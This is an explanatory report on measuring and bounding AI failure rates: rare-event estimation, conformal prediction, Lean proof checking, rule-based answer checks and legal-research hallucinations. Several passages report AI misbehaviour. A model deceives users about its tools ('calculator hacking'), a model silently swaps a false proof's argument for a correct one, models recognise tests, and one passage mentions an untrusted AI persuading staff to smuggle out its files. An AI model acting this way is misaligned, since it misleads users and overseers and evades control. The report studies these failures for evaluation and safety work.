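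The problem also arises with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

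Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. An early version improved the forecast but also raised the model's highest probability of leaking the password from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler form of training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so the technique remains untested on frontier models.

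### Making failures common enough to count

Testers can use importance sampling instead of extrapolation: they make failures more common in the test, then correct the estimate. Suppose one input in a million makes a model fail. A tester draws 1,000 inputs from an altered mix in which failure-causing inputs are 100,000 times as common, and about 100 of the 1,000 fail. Counting each failure as 1/100,000 of a failure gives 0.001 failures per 1,000 inputs, or one in a million. In practice, each input has its own weight, which is its probability in the real mix divided by its probability in the altered one.

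*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared this approach with extrapolation on three tiny models. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a model would choose a particular token when given random inputs, for tokens it chose between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Methods that fitted a statistical pattern to the model's internal numbers did worse, but still better than ordinary sampling.

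But importance sampling needs examples of the failure, which can be impossible to find. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. If a model misbehaved only when it saw a secret phrase, finding the phrase would be just as hard, and this shortcut for estimating the risk wouldn't work.

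*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark to test a method that estimates the chance of a failure in stages. A one-in-a-million event can be treated as six one-in-ten events in a row. At each stage, the method keeps the internal states closest to failure, makes varied copies of them and measures what share get even closer. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, the new method generally beat the best of the older extrapolation methods. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate. For a rare but serious error, a developer might sensibly prefer the less accurate method, since missing a failure could be far worse than doing some extra testing after a false alarm.

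These experiments predicted single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied full answers from five small chat models to 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the safest model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A developer who tries each request only once can therefore miss most of the requests that sometimes get a harmful answer.

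Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues instead sampled from an altered version of each model that was more likely to give harmful answers, then reweighted the results. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that innocuous rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the probability for another.

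*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents a related method for checking whether safety training worked. In the main example, training had taught a model to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through its running time. Typically, neither the original nor the trained model failed in 2,000 runs, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand runs to measure the two failure rates directly.

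One method for estimating rare failure rates reverses the changes that training made to the token probabilities, then keeps shifting them in the same direction until failures are common. In one batch of 1,024 runs, 124 failed. The method uses the token probabilities in those failures to calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with the size of the shift, then extrapolates back to the trained model's failure rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000.

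In one test, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer, but Reichherzer and colleagues cite this as an example of a result where the true rate may be like this one instead of zero. OpenAI could check, because it has the model's full token probabilities from before and after training, which the method needs. Outside testers usually can't get those for a commercial model.

### Checking forecasts against real use

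A forecast that is precise for test prompts can still be wrong for the prompts customers write. OpenAI tries to avoid this with its replay method, which starts from real conversations and which it used on 54,000 coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked whether forecasts made this way came true. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools the model had used.

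Across three models, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This high correlation mainly shows that the method can distinguish common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. They did better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need forecasts for these kinds, but can't know in advance which they will be.

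The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause was apparently that the simulation differed from the real product. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users asked affected the forecasts comparatively little.

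Replays are also harder for models to recognise as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

But replaying ordinary conversations is unlikely to reveal very rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of including a failure. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing riskier conversations and correcting for that choice, which is importance sampling again.

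### How conformal prediction works

A forecast estimates how many errors to expect but doesn't prevent them. Conformal prediction can limit errors while a model is in use. It uses past examples with known answers to bound the error rate on new examples from the same source.

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, sets aside some examples not used in training. Suppose a model estimates how long deliveries will take. The company checks it on 99 past deliveries that were set aside and sorts the errors, in minutes, from smallest to largest. If it wants the actual time to fall outside the predicted range at most 10% of the time, it takes the 90th smallest error, say 12 minutes, and reports each new estimate as a range of 12 minutes either way.

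The reason is simple. If the next delivery comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. For n examples and an error target α, the company uses the k-th smallest error, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. A poor one simply gets wider ranges.

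For a target of one error in a million, the company needs at least 999,999 examples. With only 99, the formula gives k = 100, but there is no 100th error, so the only range that could meet the target would include every possible delivery time. With 999,999 examples, k is also 999,999. The threshold is then the largest error in the set, so one badly recorded delivery could make every range too wide to be useful.

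Even the 10% target holds only on average over the sets of examples the company might have drawn. With 99 examples per set, 95% of sets will give a long-run error rate between about 5% and 17%. Larger sets narrow that range.

### Deleting doubtful claims

A delivery time is a number, so the company can put a range around it. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) do the equivalent for written answers by removing claims to make them less specific. Their system splits an answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score, which might depend on how often the claim reappears when the model answers again. It then deletes every claim with a score at or below a threshold.

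To set the threshold, people first check the claims in a set of example answers. For each answer, the developer records the highest score of any false claim, because the threshold must be at least that high to remove every false claim. If an answer contains claims with scores of 0.9 (true), 0.7 (false) and 0.6 (true), the developer records 0.7, and a threshold of 0.7 would also delete the true claim that scored 0.6. With 99 answers and a 10% target, the developer again uses the 90th smallest recorded score as the threshold. On average, at least 90% of new answers will then contain no false claims after the deletions.

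In tests on biographies, factual questions and mathematics, Mohri and Hashimoto achieved guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text. Those targets still allow one answer in five or ten to contain a falsehood. A stricter target requires a higher threshold, which deletes more true claims. Because an empty answer counts as correct, a system could meet any target by deleting everything. A customer therefore needs to know how much of a typical answer survives, as well as the error rate.

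The guarantee also depends on new questions resembling the ones used to set the threshold. If the company used questions about famous people and customers ask about obscure people, the model may give high scores to many more false claims, and the 10% limit no longer applies. The same can happen when the developer updates the model.

Even without such a change, the limit applies to all questions together, not to each kind. Suppose that 90% of questions are in English and 5% of the answers to them contain a false claim, while for the remaining questions, in other languages, the figure is 55%:

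0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%

The company has kept its promise, yet some of its customers get wrong answers more than half the time. It could set a separate threshold for each language, but it would need enough checked examples in each and would have to think of the relevant groups beforehand. Severe errors are a similar problem, because the 10% may include all of them.

### Testing one question many times

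Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, tries to avoid averaging over questions by bounding the error rate for each one separately. The model answers the same question repeatedly, and an automatic checker marks each answer valid or invalid. After n answers, the system adds a margin for chance to the share that were invalid:

margin = √( ln(2 × log₂(2n) / δ) / 2n )

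Here δ is the accepted risk of a wrong verdict, set at 5% in the experiments. If the invalid share plus the margin is within the chosen limit, the system generates one more answer and shows it to the user. If the share minus the margin is above the limit, it abstains. Otherwise it keeps sampling, and abstains if it has reached no verdict after 40 answers.

Mohandas tested the method on a Llama model. The system answered all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, and the checker found no errors in those answers. Abstaining was often right, since the hard questions included some about future events. But the limit in this experiment allowed the system to approve questions that the model got wrong up to 40% of the time.

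The reported numbers also don't fit the formula. With a 40% limit, the margin is small enough only after 17 valid answers in a row, yet the system supposedly approved the easy questions after an average of 9.3. Either the experiment used a different margin or the average is wrong. The published formula would require about 32,000 error-free answers to a single question to support a 1% limit. This is very cautious, since a test of fixed size could support the same limit with about 300 error-free answers by the rule of three. Even 300 answers per question would be too slow and expensive for most products.

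The method depends on the accuracy of its checker. If the checker accepts the same false birthday every time, the system will approve the question with high confidence. The system also shows the user a new answer that the checker hasn't examined, because the proof requires one. A company with a reliable checker would do better to show one of the answers that had already passed.

Mohandas also proposes counting only errors above a chosen level of severity. This would suit rare, serious errors better than a limit on all mistakes, but such errors need the lowest limits and therefore the most samples.

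### Repeated runs and a judge model

Running a model several times can also help it find a right answer. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied simple tasks such as picking out the seventh word of a sentence. If each run is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all N runs are wrong is

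(1 − p)^N

On the hardest of their three tasks, a small model was right 33% of the time. The chance that ten runs would all be wrong is 0.67^10, or about 1.8%. But the user still has to know which answer is right, and picking one at random would be no better than running the model once.

The researchers therefore added a judge, normally a second language model that accepts or rejects each answer. In the experiment, they simulated a judge that was wrong 25% of the time. If the system picks at random from the answers this judge accepts on the hardest task, the share of wrong picks is

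(0.67 × 0.25) / (0.67 × 0.25 + 0.33 × 0.75) = 40%

The judge then voted again on every accepted answer, and only those with a majority were kept. With 17 votes, the predicted share of wrong picks is below 1%, and the experiments closely matched the predictions.

That result depends on the simulated judge making each mistake independently. A real judge may make the same mistake every time it reads a given answer. If it always did, 17 votes would be no more accurate than one, and the share would stay at 40%.

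The model's own errors can repeat too. Suppose that it always fails on 5% of inputs and fails independently 10% of the time on the rest. After N runs, the chance that it has produced no right answer is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^N

One run fails 14.5% of the time. Someone who assumed that all failures were independent would expect much faster progress than this model makes:

| Runs | Expected if all failures were independent | Actual |
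|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 4 in a billion | 5.0% |

No number of runs can bring the failure rate below 5%. Rautenberg and Schippkus's theorem covers only tasks the model sometimes gets right, so it doesn't apply to inputs the model always gets wrong, and a company can't easily tell which inputs those are.

Such errors are common in practice. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard in which the model answers each question twice. Wrong answers still got past it on 9% to 20% of questions, and these were apparently mistakes that the model had made both times.

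On inputs that the model always gets wrong, extra runs can do harm, because each one gives the judge another chance to accept a false answer. If a judge accepts 5% of false answers, independently each time, there is a 64% chance that it will accept at least one of 20. Rautenberg and Schippkus's formula for the failure of the whole system leaves out this risk. It counts a failure only when the judge accepts nothing, so a system whose judge accepted every answer would have a failure rate of zero.

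A judge is more useful when it has something the first model lacked, such as the original document or, for some programs and mathematics, a proof that a computer can check.

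## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

Even if a model has only a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one solution. In mathematics, a computer can pick out that solution by checking every step of each proof.

Formal verification uses a computer-checked proof to show that an output or program satisfies a precisely written specification. It provides the closest thing to a complete guarantee that any current model's work can have, but the guarantee covers only what the specification states.

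### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people write both mathematical statements and their proofs. A Lean proof is itself a small program. One example, adapted from the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*, proves that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, given a proof h of "A and B", "B and A" follows. The symbol ∧ means "and". The second line is the proof, written as a program. Lean treats a proof of "A and B" as a pair, with a proof of A (h.left) and a proof of B (h.right), and the program returns these in the opposite order.

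The first line requires a proof of B followed by a proof of A, and the checker tests whether the program returns them in that order. Since h.right proves B and h.left proves A, the checker accepts the program. If a model had written ⟨h.left, h.right⟩, the checker would have rejected the program because a proof of A was in the place of a proof of B.

Long proofs contain enormous numbers of steps like this, and Lean checks them with a small program called the kernel. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain that users have to trust the kernel but not the proofs it checks. It doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a language model wrote a proof, or how many attempts failed first.

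In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof. According to ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か*, several checkers accepted it, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as Mathlib defines it.

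### Bugs in the checker

The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous puzzle about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with help from AI, and Lean accepted it only because it exploited a flaw in the kernel. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the flaw was reported, according to their account as quoted by a forum user (skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*).

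The main defence is to run several kernels, written separately in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. But a proof can exploit different bugs in different kernels. Lean's developers say in their 2026 release notes that nanoda, an independent checker, did not share the July flaw but had recently had a different one, and that Kumar had shown how one proof could exploit both. Another set of Lean release notes describes a bogus proof that nanoda also accepted.

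An ordinary mistake in a proof is very unlikely to get past several proof-checking kernels. A model that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever passes is more worrying, because this also amounts to a search for bugs in the kernels. Even so, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs.

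Users can also weaken the check without noticing. In September, the security company Trail of Bits "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines by using an option that trusts ordinary compiled code as well as Lean's kernel (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). For one absurd input, Lean's definition of a text operation gave an empty text, while the compiled code gave a non-empty one. Together they implied that the two texts were equal, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, and here the list included the trust in compiled code, but users have to check it.

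### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts formed 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, by the count in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean for mathematics.

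The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error. Retraction Watch reported that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code.

We would expect this if Lean catches such errors, but it is weak evidence, because the three withdrawals had a single cause and about 55% of the papers had no code. Even if Lean checks were useless, one error in a random paper would have had about a 55% chance of being in a paper without code. The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust the check. If Lean code had covered that argument, the wrong sign would have left a step that didn't follow, and the kernel would have rejected it.

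OpenAI could have published only the results that had been verified in Lean, but it released the others as well, warning that they might contain errors. It also revised 14 more manuscripts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought the company should have announced the verified papers first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

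Waiting would also have had a drawback, because more than half of the papers had no Lean code, and experts can use a promising argument, or find its mistake, before anyone has formalised it. A wrong proof of an obscure theorem also does much less harm than a wrong drug dose.

### Whether the statement is the right one

A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main result. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with code that Xena counts, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything.

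Even when the code states the main theorem, someone must check that the statement means what people think it means. The Xena post gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false in Lean because its natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If somebody accidentally includes conditions that no number can meet, the theorem becomes trivially true, and the kernel will accept a proof of it. A theorem's name doesn't guarantee what it states, either. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and call it "TheRiemannHypothesis".

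This risk is small for the real Riemann hypothesis because experts have checked its definition in Mathlib. Other statements depend on definitions that almost nobody has read. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to understand the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them.

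According to the post, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that it has been proved. This is reasonable, because a wrong entry in the list would probably make the classification false and therefore impossible to prove. But the proof doesn't rule out a mistake that weakens the theorem.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean. They warn that formalising everything as quickly as possible would probably do lasting damage.

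### A proof held back by a committee

A proved statement can be precise and match the accompanying paper but still not answer the question people cared about. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had shown that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. The company described this as part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize.

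OpenAI let a committee of five physicists decide what to do with the 1,147-page proof. The physicists said they wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. They therefore withheld an AI system's work because of doubts about its accuracy, although OpenAI had already announced the result.

The committee later released the Lean code and then the manuscript. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the result is the kind of "weak existence" that the official problem description explicitly excludes unless the solver also proves certain properties of the theory. A follow-up, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, complains that the committee's assessments mainly compared the Lean code with the written claims. If the critic is right, the code could match those claims completely and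 still not show that OpenAI had solved the part of the prize problem it said it had.

### A true theorem with a different written proof

Most mathematicians will read the paper, not the code, so they also need to know whether the two contain the same argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the arguments can differ. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to put this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that the code had passed might think the original proof was right.

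In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the flow of fluids, with Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the code and found differences. The paper limits the size of one quantity using four extra derivatives, but the closest result in the code needs five, so the code's result is weaker. Elsewhere, the two use different arguments and reach different bounds.

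The code still proves the theorem. OpenAI told Hindustan Times that its models might have produced two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who uses the four-derivative bound in another paper can't rely on the Lean check for that bound.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in general, resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like the theorem that every model must hallucinate, this is a worst-case result. It rules out a translator that handles every possible text correctly, but we can infer little from it about how often a good one will fail on ordinary papers.

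### Proofs about software

The same method works for programs, because a program is also precisely defined. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. The system had about 8,700 lines of code, and the project took roughly 20 person-years. The amount of work required limited full verification to a few critical systems.

AI is making the proofs much easier to produce. The company Logical Intelligence reported in May 2026 that its AI agent, Aleph, had solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a test based on a university mathematics competition. The best systems had solved less than 2% the summer before, according to Logical Intelligence (2026). Aleph also scored 94% on a test that involves verifying real software. But PutnamBench supplies the formal statements, so it measures only whether a system can prove them.

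*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a commercial use. The researchers take cryptographic code written in the language Rust, use tools to convert it into Lean, and have Aleph and another AI system prove that it matches a mathematical specification. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so an AI error in a proof can't produce a false theorem. A mistake in the conversion could still do harm, because the theorem would then be about a slightly different program from the one customers run.

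People usually write the specification, but AI can do that too. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) let AI agents study three existing programs, decide what each should do, and prove it. The agents produced over 1,200 checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. However, an agent may read a faulty program and write a specification that treats the fault as correct. The autopilot bugs show that this doesn't always happen, but the number of theorems doesn't measure how often it does.

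Bugs can also lie outside what a proof covers. One researcher looked for faults in a program with Lean proofs and found none in the proved code. But she found an input that could disable the program, because nobody had specified how it should handle such inputs. She also found a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program depends on.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

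Most companies want to check ordinary answers rather than theorems. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks do this for answers that depend on written rules. They have been generally available since August 2025 as part of Bedrock, Amazon's service for businesses that build products on AI models.

A company uploads a document such as its policy on parental leave, and a language model translates the rules into logic. Staff can inspect and correct the translation. When a chatbot answers a question from a customer or employee, language models translate the question and answer into the same logic. A solver, a conventional program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, then tests whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or depends on facts that nobody has supplied.

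Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". The figure seems to refer to soundness, which *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a 2025 paper by Amazon researchers, reports as above 99%. Soundness that high means that the system very rarely approves a statement that the rules don't support, not that 99% of the chatbot's answers are right.

A checker can let few wrong answers through by approving very little. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the checker approves 300 of the right ones and one of the wrong ones. It has stopped 99% of the wrong answers, and only one in 301 approved answers is wrong. But it has also failed to approve two-thirds of the right answers. Customers need to know both how often approved answers are wrong and what share of right answers the checker fails to approve, just as they need to know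 how often a model abstains.

The solver's reasoning is a mathematical proof, but the 99% is a measured success rate, because the translation can fail. For example, a policy may say that leave is available to staff who "are full-time or have worked here for a year and have passed probation". This has two readings:

- (full-time or one year) and passed probation
- full-time or (one year and passed probation)

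A new full-time employee still on probation gets leave under the second reading but not under the first. The solver will correctly prove the answer under whichever reading the system uses, but the employee will get a wrong answer if the company meant the other one.

Amazon reduces this risk by translating the same text several times and checking that the versions agree. This catches random errors, but if every model makes the same mistake, the versions will still agree. A person can review the rules in advance but not every customer's question, which may include a phrase such as "I started last spring" that must be converted to a number of months. The check also can't detect that the policy itself is out of date.

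### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal would extend proofs to what an AI system does in the physical world. In May 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
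- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is right

The AI system could be as opaque as today's language models. It could even write its own proof, since the verifier would reject a false one. The guarantee may also be a limit on probability, such as less than a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident in a year.

The main objection concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also from 2024, that a proof establishes facts about symbols, not about the world, and that the most serious threats involve systems too complex to model adequately. A little probability theory shows how much this matters:

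P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

If a proof limits the first term to one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the bound on harm is still about 1%, and further work on the proof can't lower it.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that no model of the world will be complete. One response is to use a cautious model, which covers a range of possible conditions, instead of an exact one. Suppose a delivery robot travels at a speed v of 10 metres per second. Its braking distance is v²/(2μg), where g is the strength of gravity and μ measures the grip of its tyres. On a dry road, μ may be 0.9, and the robot stops in 5.7 metres. If a proof that the robot will stop in time must hold for any μ from 0.2 to 0.9, the robot has to leave 25.5 metres. The proof doesn't require an exact prediction of the road surface, but this is much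 more room than the robot needs on a dry road.

These proofs work well when engineers know which quantities matter and can find safe limits for them. For example, black ice can push the friction coefficient μ below 0.2, but sensors might detect that and switch the robot to a simpler, safer program. It is much harder to put limits on how a person will respond to advice or what a new molecule will do in the body. The safety specification has a similar problem, since "don't harm anyone" can't be made precise the way "don't cause an accident at this junction" can.

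Dalrymple has led a £59 million programme on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, for a British government research agency. So far, the clearest progress has been in software, where proofs that take less work help directly and the world model can be little more than a description of a computer. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* reports that the company BlueRock specified NOVA and proved it correct. NOVA is a hypervisor, a program that separates several operating systems running on one machine. Its engineers must update the specification and proofs as the code changes.

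A verified hypervisor could help confine an untrusted AI system, and the proof would not require a theory of human behaviour. But the proof would not cover a case where the model persuaded an employee to carry its files out of the building.

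## Accuracy promised in advertising, contracts and insurance

Few customers can ask for a computer-checked proof, so most have to rely on what a company claims in its advertising and what it agrees to pay for in its contract, which often differ.

### Legal research tools sold as "hallucination-free"

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters dominate legal research in the United States. In 2023 and 2024, both promoted AI tools as a way to avoid invented cases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". The method, retrieval-augmented generation, searches a database of real legal documents and gives the language model the results along with the question.

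Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 questions, which they registered in advance so that they couldn't choose them to suit the results. They asked 80 general research questions, 70 about particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 about simple facts, and 22 based on a false premise. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who hadn't seen the first grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them.

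An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Share of questions | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | 21% | 44% | about 45% |

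In the third row, Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI, but only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, which had no database to search.

Some of the errors were serious. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the US Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*. It also generated a statement that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

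LexisNexis's promise could still be true in a narrow sense, because a linked citation can lead to a real document even if that document doesn't support the answer. In a separate example, someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it offered a real case that another judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited the school desegregation case *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also have "hallucination-free" citations. LexisNexis later said it had promised "not perfection", only that the linked citations were free of hallucinations.

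### The vendors' objections and later tests

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The company told Law360 (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*) that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for something it wasn't meant to do. LawNext (2024) added that the "nearly zero" remark was about the Westlaw tool, which the researchers hadn't tested. Both objections were fair. But Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

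Westlaw's higher error rate may be partly due to longer answers, which leave more room for mistakes. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's with the same number of errors per word, its error rate would have risen from 17% to roughly 26%, which would explain about half of the gap.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on real customer questions, and that the study included types of question it rarely sees. This may explain some of the difference, but hallucination rates were also high on general research questions, and the tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, which are probably the least typical. Thomson Reuters published the 90% figure without the questions or grades behind it, so outsiders couldn't check it. The company also said the product's home page had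 always warned of occasional inaccuracies.

The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, but its results describe products from spring 2024. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to about 200 research questions from law firms. ChatGPT and three specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy. Their weighted overall scores were 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for lawyers working without AI. But fewer of the lawyers' answers scored zero, so the average may hide a difference in the worst errors.

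That test can't show whether LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have improved, because neither took part. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, so the published results probably overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

Lawyers also need a tool that flags when no suitable case exists. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models 5,314 passages from court opinions and asked which of several listed holdings, or legal conclusions, the cited case stood for. For 1,670 passages, Demir had removed the right holding from the list, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six language models, mostly inexpensive ones set to do little reasoning, still picked a holding for 38% to 86% of those passages.

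On the trick questions, where the right holding was not on the list, Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose a wrong holding in only 30% of cases. But it also answered "none of these" in 26% of the cases where the right holding was on the list, while every language model did this less than 8% of the time. Compared with the best language model, Jev avoided about 130 wrong citations on the trick questions and caused at least 660 more unnecessary lookups. Counting only those two kinds of error, Jev is the better choice only if a wrong citation does more harm than about five unnecessary lookups, which is almost certainly true for a document going to a judge.

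### Invented cases in court

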